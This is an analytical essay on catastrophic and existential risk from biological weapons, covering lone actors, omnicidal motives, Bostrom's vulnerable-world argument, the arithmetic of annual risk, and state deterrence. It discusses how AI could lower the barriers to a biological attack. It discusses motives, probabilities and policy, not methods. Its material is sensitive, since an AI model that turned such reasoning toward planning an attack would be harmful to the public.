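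Attempts may not be independent, though. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and half were carried out by people inspired by a group but not connected to it. Some studies have found that media coverage of suicides and mass shootings leads to imitation. If biological attacks spread in the same way, a long quiet period would be weak evidence of safety, because the first widely reported attempt could prompt several others. The Covid-19 pandemic was a partial test of whether publicity alone has this effect, and it does not appear to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. However, the pandemic was not a terrorist success, and lone actors may respond differently from organisations.

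Pinker doubts that anyone can assign meaningful probabilities to such events, and calls a figure such as 0.001 or 0.0001 "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". This objection applies to Righetti's estimate but also weakens Pinker's own argument, because someone who cannot tell one in a thousand from one in ten thousand has little basis for calling the danger negligible. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that nobody has carried out a real biological attack with AI. This lack of experience is one reason informed people still disagree.

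### Whether skill and malice go together

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, goes further than Karnofsky's point that few people both can make a biological weapon and want to. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. A person who could make a biological weapon today probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career, and so a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill people usually lacks the skill and patience. Like Karnofsky, Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation.

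Righetti assumes nearly the opposite about intent, that biologists are ten times as likely to try as science graduates and 30 times as likely as everyone else. One reason is that biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible. They are also more likely to succeed, and someone with a 20 per cent chance of success after three months of work has more reason to begin than someone with a 1 per cent chance after a year. The survey respondents also estimated that experts would try at a far higher rate than everyone else.

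The two positions are compatible, because Amodei is writing about the wish to kill many people, while Righetti's rate covers only those who also choose a disease as their weapon and work on it for a month. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a million untrained people and one in five million biologists want to commit mass murder each year. If one in a hundred of those untrained people would consider a disease practical, and all of those biologists would, the attempt rates would be 0.01 and 0.2 per million. A biologist would then be 20 times as likely to try, despite being a fifth as likely to want mass murder. If AI made a disease seem equally practical to everyone, the untrained rate would rise a hundredfold to 1 per million, above the biologists' rate.

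Evidence on the correlation between skill and the intention to kill on a mass scale is hard to find. In Righetti's model, people without a science degree outnumber science graduates ten to one, yet graduates account for about half of the weapons plots where the plotter's education is on record. This suggests that trained people are more likely to attempt a biological attack, but it rests on a handful of cases. Famous examples, such as the one Amodei mentions, are even less useful. Ted Kaczynski was a mathematician who killed people with mail bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Skilled attackers like him do more damage and are harder to catch, so they are likely to be overrepresented among the cases people remember.

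The most relevant individual case is Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001. The letters killed five people and injured 17, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ivins died in 2008 without standing trial. Amodei treats him as a rare exception to the rule that people with his skills do not want to kill. But according to Righetti, Ivins's alleged motive was to win political support for continuing an anthrax vaccine research programme. If the FBI was right, Ivins's career was the reason for the attack, whereas Amodei expects a career to restrain people.

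The Ivins case is weaker evidence that experts want to kill on a mass scale. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, and a plan to win support for a vaccine would not have required thousands of deaths. If Ivins was guilty, his case shows that a trained insider may use a biological weapon for an ordinary, selfish reason. That is a good reason to monitor people with access to dangerous materials, but it does little to support a rate of 0.3 per million for attempts to cause an epidemic.

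Airline pilots are also trained professionals with a lot to lose, and their job gives them the means to kill hundreds of people. Righetti cites six attempts at murder-suicide by commercial pilots between 1970 and 2024, or about 0.3 per million pilots per year. Righetti adopts the same rate for biologists, which is about 20 times the rate of public mass shootings among American adults. A good career evidently does not prevent such acts altogether. But this rate is probably too high for an attack that takes months of preparation, because a pilot can crash an aircraft within minutes and may be thinking mainly of suicide.

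### Whether easier attacks would tempt more people

In the AI scenario, Righetti assumes that the rate of attempts doubles, to 0.06 per million for science graduates and 0.02 per million for others. In the invented example above, the rate for untrained people rose a hundredfold. Which increase is more realistic depends on how many people already want to cause mass death but dismiss using a disease as impractical. Past biological plots provide little evidence about these people, because most of them never began one.

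Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, argues in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023) that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. He notes that the deadliest terrorist attack so far killed about 3,000 people and the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five, so extrapolating from them would make a civilisation-ending attack seem absurd. But he expects technology to reduce the skill, resources and motivation that an attack requires, which would bring in a different kind of attacker. Terrorists use violence for political ends, whereas people who believe that the world would be better without humans might see no point in killing a few thousand, and would act only if they had a real chance of killing everyone. However many such people there were, they would not appear in any record of past attacks.

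The argument is a good reason not to treat the historical rate as an upper limit. It doesn't provide a new rate, though, because an empty record is equally consistent with a thousand such people and with none. Righetti's estimate partly addresses this problem because it starts from what people believe instead of what they have done with biological weapons. Its median is lower than the estimates from past incidents, but the estimate assumes that people with these beliefs act on them about as often as other extremists do. Kaufman suspects that some of them would be unusually capable and careful, and would work in secret for years, believing they were doing right.

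AI would probably affect some of the four conditions for an attack more than others. A system that guided someone through the work could make an unfamiliar weapon less daunting and shorten the months of effort. It would not obviously make anyone want mass death or accept indiscriminate killing. As a possible exception, Amodei suggests that advances in biology may eventually allow attacks aimed at particular populations. Such a weapon could appeal to groups that reject contagious diseases today because an outbreak would kill their own supporters.

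Amodei says the best objection to his fears is that disturbed people might not use such a weapon even if AI made it easy. The weapon could infect the attacker, it does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and most disturbed people may lack the patience for a process that takes months even with guidance. Amodei accepts that this may be true but calls it "very flimsy protection", because the motives of disturbed people can change without warning and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have shown plenty of patience. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of one across millions of people and a few years.

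The objection is stronger than Amodei allows if AI only advises and the attacker still has to do months of practical work, because most violent people are impulsive and would still give up. The objection would be much weaker if attackers could also hand the practical work to automated laboratories or commercial services. A biological attack would then take about as much commitment as a bombing does now, which would make Pinker's comparison with bombings more relevant.

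## Lone actors who want to kill everyone

Omnicidal intent, the aim of killing everyone or ending civilisation, is presumably much rarer than the wish to kill thousands. But if technology ever let one person destroy the world, a single person with this aim would be enough, and some philosophers argue that a population of billions is bound to contain one. They are multiplying a very small probability by a very large number of people, and nobody has measured either number.

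### What counts as omnicidal intent

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would destroy the world if everyone on Earth had a button that could do it. Most terrorists would not, because their goals depend on the world surviving. Someone who pressed the button to cause extinction would have to want everyone else dead and accept their own death, a combination Torres calls "true omnicide". Someone who only wanted to end industrial civilisation might not want to kill anyone, though many people would probably die. The definition above covers both aims.

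Expecting the end of the world is different from wanting to cause it. In a 2010 poll that Torres cites, 41 per cent of Americans thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and hardly any of them are dangerous. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) distinguish believers who prepare for God or some other outside force to end the world from the few who have omnicidal intent because they think they must end it themselves.

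Reckless people do not want to kill everyone either, even if they could do as much damage as someone who does. Torres thinks that far more people might cause a global catastrophe by accident than on purpose. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) define intent more broadly in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They call the killing of almost everyone intentional if it grew out of an intention to kill anyone, as courts do when a murderer's bullet hits a bystander. A war that wiped out humanity would be intentional omnicide under their definition, even if no government had wanted that result. This is a sensible way to classify disasters, but it can't be used to estimate how many people would choose to kill everyone if they could.

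People with the same motive may also want different things. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) lists the possible aims as killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. The aim limits which methods are suitable. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a radical environmental group called RISE, which had no use for a weapon that would leave the planet uninhabitable because it hoped to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries.

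### The people in the record

Besides rogue states and superintelligent machines, Torres lists three kinds of people who might kill everyone if they could: religious terrorists, ecoterrorists, and "idiosyncratic actors" with private grievances, who may be the most numerous. Kallenborn and Ackerman add negative utilitarians, who hold that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a strict version of this view seems to recommend a "benevolent world-exploder". Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had adopted the view. The nearest case since they wrote is probably the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, by a man who believed it wrong to bring people into existence and who killed only himself.

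The real cases that Torres discusses include the following.

| Case | What happened | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, 1999 | Killed 13 people at Columbine High School | Revenge on their school, though Harris also wrote of killing mankind |
| Marvin Heemeyer, 2004 | Wrecked buildings in a Colorado town with an armoured bulldozer, then shot himself | Revenge for a zoning dispute |
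| James Lee, 2010 | Took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building before police killed him | An end to human births |
| Ted Kaczynski | Killed three people with bombs over 17 years | The end of industrial civilisation |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | Attacked the Tokyo subway | A world war that its own members would survive |
| Heaven's Gate, 1997 | 39 members killed themselves | Escape from an Earth about to be "recycled" |

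None of these people tried to kill everyone. Torres judges that Harris, Klebold, Lee and Kaczynski would probably have pressed a doomsday button, but this is a guess, since none of them had one. Heemeyer's grudge was against a town, so Torres imagines a similar man with a grudge against civilisation. Torres finds no notable group that has combined suicide with the aim of killing everyone else. Aum expected to survive its war, and Heaven's Gate attacked nobody.

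Torres anticipates the objection that such cases are only anecdotes, and replies that if one person could destroy the world, the statistical outliers are exactly the people to study. That is reasonable for deciding what warning signs to look for, but the cases don't show how common such people are. The people on the list are there because they became notorious, and like the record of past attacks, the list leaves out anyone who kept the same wish secret.

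### The apocalyptic residual

The argument that these people will eventually cause a catastrophe has three premises: some people would destroy the world if they could, threats of punishment do not deter them, and the means of mass destruction are spreading to more people. If all three are true, somebody who wants to destroy the world will sooner or later be able to, unless society keeps the means out of reach.

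The best-known version comes from the philosopher Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered "easy nukes", which anybody could make from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government might ban physics or confiscate glass, but the secret would leak or somebody abroad would rediscover it. Extortionists, nihilists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Real nuclear bombs require materials that are very hard to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom considers this lucky, since nobody knew in advance that bombs would be hard to make.

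Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation "even at high cost to themselves". This group is larger than the group who want to kill everyone, because it also includes people who would blow up one city out of revenge. Enough of these people could together destroy civilisation even if none of them wanted to. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide, but he offers no data for this figure. He counts civilisation as devastated if 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people, die. If each attacker killed a million people, 1,200 attackers would reach that threshold.

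A more destructive weapon would need fewer attackers to do the same damage, so it could be harder to make and still be as dangerous. Bostrom compares two weapons that each take a semi-skilled team of five a year to build. He thinks most cities would probably escape if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but he expects civilisation to fall within a few years if it were a disease that could kill billions after one release. He calls it an open question whether any such technology exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that none does.

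### Adding up small probabilities

Suppose that n people have the means to destroy the world, and that each has an independent chance q of doing so in a given year. Each person refrains with probability 1 − q, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − q)^n, and

annual risk = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| People with the means | q = 1 in 100 million | q = 1 in 10 million | q = 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
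| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 100 million | 63% | more than 99.9% | almost 100% |

If each of a million capable people has a one in ten million chance of destroying the world in a given year, the total risk is about 10 per cent a year and about 63 per cent over a decade. No background check could identify such people, because by any ordinary standard each of them is harmless.

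Cooper takes this reasoning to its limit in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large universe. Cooper proposes that every species able to build spacecraft soon learns to engineer living things, and destroys itself when some individual designs a disease that kills everyone. Even at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, half of all civilisations would be gone in about 700 years, and only one in a thousand would last 7,000. These figures assume that the risk never falls, but a civilisation that developed good defences or spread to other planets would escape it. The lack of visible aliens is also poor evidence for the theory, since we would expect the same if life were rare.

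The formula also treats each year's risk as independent of what happened in earlier years, which is doubtful. Bostrom's one in a million is a share of people, whereas q is a yearly chance. Suppose that one person in a million has a lasting wish to destroy the world. A random group of a million people then has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it includes none, the group is safe until new people join it. If it includes one, the annual risk depends on how soon that person acts. A decade without an attack after a dangerous technology became available would therefore be mildly reassuring, whereas under the formula it would not change the estimated risk.

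The value of q is also unlikely to stay constant. Bostrom expects a first attack to inspire imitators. Critch and Tsimerman imagine a future in which people compete to commit the worst atrocities in simulated worlds, and some come to want to commit real ones.

### Fewer malicious people or fewer people with access

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual (the people who want to destroy the world) would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation might be one, a hundred or ten thousand. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between half the residual's present size and all of it, a range of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across three orders of magnitude, halving the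 residual prevents about 10 per cent of catastrophes, or about 5 per cent if the range is six orders.

The same arithmetic applies to access. The number of attackers is the number of people with the means multiplied by the share who would use them, so halving either has the same effect. But restricting access can achieve much larger reductions. If a technology still requires special equipment, a licensing system might limit it to a thousand vetted people instead of a million, and nobody knows how to make malice a thousand times rarer. Bostrom therefore thinks that screening laboratory staff could help for the first few years after a dangerous discovery.

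If the ingredients were as common as glass, restricting access would fail too. Bostrom then sees no general solution except preventive policing so thorough that the state could intercept anyone who began to prepare an attack. He describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's income. He says almost nothing about the dangers, which he regards as well known. But a government that could watch everybody all the time would itself be a serious danger, which would have to be weighed against a risk that may not exist.

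### Whether the wish leads to an attempt

The first premise is probably true. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would want to exterminate humanity. It is much less clear that such people would try to do it. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola, whom they quote, said he would sacrifice himself to press a button "if it meant millions of people would die", but he is not known to have attacked anyone. The Gaia Liberation Front called humanity a "virus", but it subtitled its manifesto "A Modest Proposal", after Jonathan Swift's satire, so it is hard to know how much of it was meant seriously. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants humanity to disappear but rejects violence.

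Righetti's estimates for other kinds of extremism imply that at most one extremist in 6,000 acts each year. If one capable person in a million wanted to kill everyone, and such people acted at that rate, q would be no more than about one in six billion. A million people with the means would then pose an annual risk of less than 0.02 per cent. But a far larger share could act if a world-destroying weapon were as easy to use as the button in the thought experiment.

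Amodei's doubt that disturbed people have the patience for months of work applies here too, since Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that individuals might come to want extinction through extreme depression, personal trauma or delusions. Ideology is more compatible with patience. Torres notes that the largest demographic in the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental network, was well-educated men comfortable with technology. But members mostly avoided killing people, so their education is weak evidence of how competent an omnicidal person would be.

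The premise that punishment won't deter attackers is strongest for someone who expects to die with everyone else, since that person has nothing to lose. Bostrom argues that deterrence would be inadequate even if every attacker were sure to be caught. Groups that hope to survive, like Aum or RISE, do have something to lose, although believers in a prophecy may not take the threat of punishment seriously. The failure of deterrence alone does not make catastrophe likely, because police can still arrest attackers who aren't deterred, and they have more time to discover an attack that takes a year to prepare.

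### Whether anyone has the means

Some destructive tools and skills are spreading. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that student teams in an international biology competition now do work that, a few years earlier, only experienced professionals in advanced laboratories could do. But this doesn't mean that anyone can destroy the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman find that the ambition of violent groups has far exceeded their ability, though they identify three ways terrorists might still do existential harm.

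In an existential attack, terrorists would try to destroy humanity directly, most plausibly with an engineered disease, or indirectly, by provoking a nuclear war between states. This would take extraordinary ability. In a spoiler attack, they would sabotage an effort to prevent some other disaster, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. Many groups and perhaps some lone actors could do that, but it would matter only if a disaster were already on its way. The civilisation-threatening asteroid that Kallenborn and Ackerman mention, discovered in 2022, will not cross Earth's orbit for centuries. The third possibility, systemic harm, is a side effect of terrorism with ordinary aims, as when governments become so preoccupied with one attack that they neglect a greater danger. It requires no intent to kill everyone, and nobody could rely on it as a plan.

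Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is extremely low in the near to medium term, though not zero. Their ratings are preliminary and qualitative, so "extremely low" could mean one in ten thousand or one in a billion. Still, the theoretical argument rests on the assumption that many people have the means, and Kallenborn and Ackerman give good reasons to think that nobody does yet.

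Killing everyone would be even harder. Kallenborn and Ackerman report that public-health responses and the natural limits on disease make extinction very hard to cause, and that experts disagree about whether biotechnology will overcome these obstacles. A weapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave 80 million people alive. It would also kill more than six times as many people as Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so his argument does not depend on anyone being able to cause extinction. However, if Montague is right about the hardest step, a lone actor could not cause either devastation or extinction with a new disease.

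For now, lone actors may also need help from people who share their aim. Kallenborn and Ackerman think an existential attack is much more feasible for a group of at least several people than for one person, and a group normally needs a common ideology. Depression and private delusions can make one person want to kill everyone, but they are a poor basis for recruiting others, and few ideologies call for the death of all humanity. But Kallenborn and Ackerman name AI among the technologies that could lower the barriers considerably. If an AI system could do the work of the missing collaborators, someone with omnicidal intent would no longer have to recruit anyone, and n in the formula would begin to rise from what is probably zero towards the number of people with access to such a system.

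## States: capable but deterred

A lone actor who wants to kill everyone probably lacks the means. A government may well have them, but its leaders have a country to lose, so states are commonly considered unlikely to cause a catastrophe even though they are the most capable class. This reasoning is well founded for an attack that a leader orders openly. It is weaker for a secret attack, and it does not apply to a laboratory leak.

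### Four premises

The argument from deterrence has four premises:

1. Leaders want to stay alive and in power, and want their countries to survive.
2. Investigators would trace a catastrophic attack to the state responsible.
3. Retaliation, or the spread of a disease to the state's own people, would cost the leaders more than they could gain.
4. Leaders control their weapons programmes, so nobody releases a weapon against their wishes.

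The first three premises concern a choice. A leader who weighs the costs will hold back if

p × R + B > G

Here p is the chance that investigators trace the attack, R is the loss from retaliation, B is the loss from disease at home (blowback), and G is the gain. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose G is 10 and R is 100. If the weapon does not spread from person to person, B is close to zero, and the leader is deterred when p is above 10 per cent. If the weapon is contagious and B is 50, the leader is deterred even if nobody could trace the attack. But if other governments would respond with mere sanctions, so that R is only 5, a leader with a non-contagious weapon will use it even if the attack is certain to be traced.

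Deterrence should therefore work best against a contagious attack on a powerful enemy, and worst against a small attack on a weak one. The fourth premise is different because threats cannot prevent a catastrophe that no leader decided to cause. A state programme could lead to catastrophe in five ways, only three of which begin with a leader's decision.

| Route | Who decides | How far deterrence applies |
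|---|---|---|
| Open use | The leader | Fully, if the victim or its allies can retaliate |
| Covert use | The leader | Only as far as the leader expects investigators to trace the attack, or the disease to reach home |
| Transfer to a proxy | The leader, then the proxy | To the handover, but not to what the proxy does afterwards |
| Theft or insider release | A thief or an employee | Only indirectly, by giving leaders a reason to guard the weapon |
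| Accident | Nobody | Only indirectly, by giving leaders a reason to be careful |

### Open use

States have used chemical weapons many times, mostly against people who could not retaliate in kind. Italy used them in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan in China, and Iraq in the 1980s against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. In the Second World War, the main European powers had large stocks but did not use them on the battlefield, partly for fear of retaliation. Saddam Hussein also did not use them in 1991 against a US-led coalition that had threatened a severe response. The main exception is the First World War, when both sides had gas and kept using it. The ability to retaliate therefore does not always deter use, at least when the weapon threatens neither side's survival.

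The treaty banning chemical weapons has not ended their use. In *Time To Fund the OPCW*, an appeal to fund the body that enforces the ban, Erath (2026) writes that these weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, although most experts see little military use in them. Syria's government killed hundreds with a nerve agent in a suburb of Damascus in 2013. The United States answered later chemical attacks with missile strikes in 2017 and 2018, but Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until 2024. Russian troops have used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022. R was small in all these cases, and the leaders seem to have known it.

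Biological weapons have a shorter record. During its war in China, Japan attacked Chinese towns with several diseases, which also made some of its own soldiers ill. China could not retaliate in kind, and the danger to Japanese troops did not prevent the attacks. This is a serious counterexample to the third premise, though the diseases stayed within one region and Japan's leaders had no reason to think their own cities were at risk.

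The Soviet Union is a harder case. In 1975 it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly expanded a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Some of its work was on highly contagious diseases, which fear of blowback should have ruled out. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the contagious weapons were meant for distant targets in an all-out war. That would explain the choice, because a government already in a nuclear war has little left to fear from retaliation and may regard an epidemic that returns months later as a minor addition to its losses.

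The Soviet Union never carried out such an attack, which is consistent with the claim that deterrence prevents deliberate use. But its programme shows that fear of blowback does not always stop governments from building contagious weapons. It also suggests that deliberate use on the largest scale would most probably come during a nuclear war, when deterrence had already failed. If so, an analyst who treats biological attack and nuclear war as independent risks would count some of the same deaths twice.

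### Covert use and proxies

A leader deterred from attacking openly might attack in secret. The best recent evidence on whether secrecy works comes from poisonings. Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in a Russian prison in February 2024, and Russia said he died of natural causes. Two years later, five governments concluded in the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) that a lethal toxin had very probably killed him and that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity to administer it. They also blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, which led to the death of a British woman, Dawn Sturgess.

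Investigators traced these attacks, which supports the second premise. But in the Navalny case they had advantages that they might not have after an epidemic. They knew who the victim was, and he had died in the custody of the main suspect. Even so, they depended on biological samples smuggled out of Russia, according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026). An epidemic may infect thousands of people before anyone suspects an attack, and its early cases may look natural. The origin of Covid-19 remains disputed despite years of work by scientists and intelligence agencies.

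The penalties have been modest too. Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, responded to the Navalny finding by proposing inspections of suspect Russian sites. If Russia refused, Stricker argued, members of the chemical weapons body should suspend Russia's voting rights and impose collective penalties. Stricker also noted that US law might require new sanctions. These measures would be stronger than usual, but none would threaten a leader's survival. The Salisbury and Navalny cases are therefore weak evidence of whether a government would risk a covert attack that killed 100,000 people, because the country attacked would want far more than sanctions.

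After an attack that caused mass deaths, the leaders of a nuclear-armed state might retaliate on strong suspicion alone, so even an attack that is hard to trace is dangerous for the attacker. Acting on suspicion could also lead them to strike the wrong country.

Weak inspection makes concealment easier both before and after an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system to check compliance, and *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that this weakens both deterrence and detection. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, reports that talks on strengthening the treaty moved to drafting text in 2025 but ended the year in procedural deadlock. It also considers the norm against biological weapons strong, and a norm can restrain governments that do not fear inspectors. Chemical weapons do have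 an inspection body, but *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

Using a proxy, such as an allied militia, would help a state hide its role, but it would also give a group with its own aims a weapon that could kill the leader's own people. Most leaders have good reason to refuse, and there is no publicly confirmed case of a government giving a terrorist group a biological weapon capable of mass killing. The closest case is a disputed allegation from 1984, when the United States accused the Soviet Union of involvement in the "production, transfer and use" of toxins, in a finding quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. The accusation was based partly on reports of a yellow substance falling on villages in South-East Asia, which several scientists later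 identified as bee droppings.

### Accidents and insiders

In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released germs it was producing as a weapon. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Because the release was an accident, no threat of retaliation could have prevented it. The death toll stayed fairly low because the disease does not normally spread from person to person. A similar accident with one of the programme's contagious agents might have started an epidemic, and a similar cover story would have delayed the response.

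Secrecy still makes such events hard to assess. When an employee of a Russian plague research institute died in 2026, Russian officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). Public-health institutes also study dangerous diseases, so the death is not evidence of weapons work. But outsiders could not easily learn what had happened, and they would face the same difficulty in the first days of a serious leak.

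The risk of accidents depends on how many programmes exist, what they work on and how carefully they work. In its review of compliance with arms-control treaties during 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) concluded that North Korea and Russia had offensive biological programmes. It said Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and was renovating some of its old sites. The findings on China and Iran were more tentative. China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and the department could not tell whether it had been eliminated. The department was also concerned about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions. It said Iran had not given up its intention to do offensive research and could turn its civilian work to weapons if its leaders asked, though it was unclear whether they had ordered scientists to keep that option open.

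These judgements come from a rival government that keeps most of its evidence secret. The United States has been badly wrong before, as when it accused Iraq in 2003 of running mobile biological weapons laboratories. Still, Russia's secrecy about Soviet military sites is documented, and the State Department's careful wording on Iran suggests that it does not treat every suspicion as a finding. Most states with chemical or biological programmes seem to want them for limited purposes, such as assassinations and special military operations. Those purposes do not require a contagious agent, which lowers the danger from both accidents and deliberate use.

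A small annual chance of a leak can add up across programmes and years. Suppose eight programmes exist, the most that Carus counted at one time, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of starting an epidemic by accident. The combined risk is then about 0.8 per cent a year, or 55 per cent over a century. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and the true chance may be far lower for programmes that avoid contagious diseases. But the accident risk does not depend on how willing leaders are to order an attack. If they would never order one, accidents and insiders would account for all the risk from their programmes.

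Insiders are a problem even for governments that have given up biological weapons. If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters of 2001, the US Army laboratory where he worked gave him materials and experience that he could hardly have acquired alone, and the threat of retaliation against the United States did not deter him. A leader may also loosen control on purpose. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that commanders had orders in 1991 to use chemical and biological weapons if the coalition attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons. Such an order makes a threat of retaliation more credible because the order stands even if the leader is killed, but it also leaves the decision to officers who might misread the situation.

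### Leaders who do not want to survive

The first premise is about what leaders want, and it might not hold for a leader with strongly malevolent traits, such as sadism, psychopathy or extreme narcissism. Such people may be more common among dictators than in the general population, since ruthlessness helps in a violent struggle for power. A dictator who wanted to cause destruction would also have money and laboratories, which most lone actors lack.

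A cruel leader can still fear death, however. Saddam Hussein used chemical weapons on Kurdish civilians but not on an army that could have removed him. Joseph Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths but took great care of his own safety. Deterrence can work on such leaders, even if they care nothing for their people, as long as the punishment would reach them personally. Blowback is a weaker restraint, because a leader with a bunker and a private supply of medicine might accept an epidemic that killed much of the population.

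The danger is greatest when a malevolent leader has already lost. In March 1945, with defeat certain, Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and power supplies. He no longer cared whether the country survived him. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, worked to obstruct the order, and many local officials ignored it. The first and fourth premises both failed here, but the failure of the fourth limited the damage from the failure of the first. Germany also had nerve agents but did not use them even at the end, probably in part because German experts wrongly believed that the Allies had them too.

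Subordinates who might refuse an order to build or use a weapon are a safeguard, and replacing some of them with AI would weaken it. A leader who needs hundreds of scientists and officers has to persuade or frighten all of them, and any one might warn another country. If ten people could do the work with AI, the leader could choose the ten most loyal. But a smaller staff would include fewer people who could steal the weapon, which could make release by an insider less likely.

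### What AI changes for a capable state

States with long-established programmes probably need AI least, because they have little room to improve. The State Department judged that China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons. It also said that China probably could not make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. Advice from a language model would not remove that obstacle by itself. A government with some trained scientists but no programme might gain more, since AI could reduce the staff and time needed to start one.

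AI could also affect whether leaders want such weapons. Military planners dislike biological weapons partly because their effects are slow and hard to predict. If AI helped a government predict how a disease would spread, or protect its own population in advance, B would shrink and an attack would look more attractive. But if Montague is right that nobody can predict an organism's spread from its design, a cautious leader would know that AI could not reliably predict whether the disease would stay abroad.

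AI's effect on tracing is uncertain. AI can help investigators compare samples, spot unusual outbreaks and search records for signs of a hidden programme. But INSS warns that hostile actors could modify the algorithms that check compliance with the treaty and use them to evade it. Neither side has an obvious advantage, and most of the evidence investigators would use is secret.

A less technical problem may matter more, which is that AI could give investigators more plausible suspects. Investigators often identify a state by elimination. When five governments blamed Russia for the Salisbury poisoning, they argued that only Russia combined the means, the motive and the disregard for law. Suppose investigators think one state is nine times as likely to be guilty as all other suspects together, a probability of 90 per cent. If AI gave more groups the means and made the other suspects ten times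 as likely relative to that state, the probability would fall to about 47 per cent (odds of nine to ten), even though the evidence from the attack itself was unchanged. Wider access to AI would thus make states harder to deter, even if it gave them no new ability, and whether or not company safeguards could keep them from using the best models.

### Fear of a rival's AI

A government may begin a weapons programme because of what it thinks its rival can do. In *Trump-Xi Summit* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Nathan Paxton argues that perceptions of AI could have this effect on the United States and China. The purpose of biological research is rarely clear, since the same tools can serve medicine or war, so leaders have to guess at each other's intentions. The political scientist Robert Jervis found that leaders tend to assume the worst and let suspicion in one field spread to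 others.

American politicians and AI executives say that the United States must stay ahead in AI and keep China from sharing the gains, while some prominent people put the chance that AI will end humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. Chinese leaders might reasonably see exclusion from such a technology as a threat. They might then also revise their view of American intentions on biological weapons and prepare their own programme. The Americans would notice and become more suspicious. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side takes steps to protect itself and the other side mistakes them for preparations to attack.

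Paxton gives no evidence that China has reacted in this way, and the argument describes only what "could" or "may" happen. Its best support is the Soviet reaction after the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. Despite American openness, many people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans had continued in secret, and that belief helped to justify their own work.

Openness can even provide new material for suspicion. RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine* reports that in June 2026 the US director of national intelligence released information about American funding for more than 120 biological laboratories. Feshchuk's *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*, published on a Russian state news site, reports that within days a Russian general called the documents proof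 that Ukraine had broken the treaty. Funding a laboratory that studies diseases does not violate the treaty. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the general believed the accusation or simply found it useful as wartime propaganda, and Paxton's argument requires that leaders believe such accusations.

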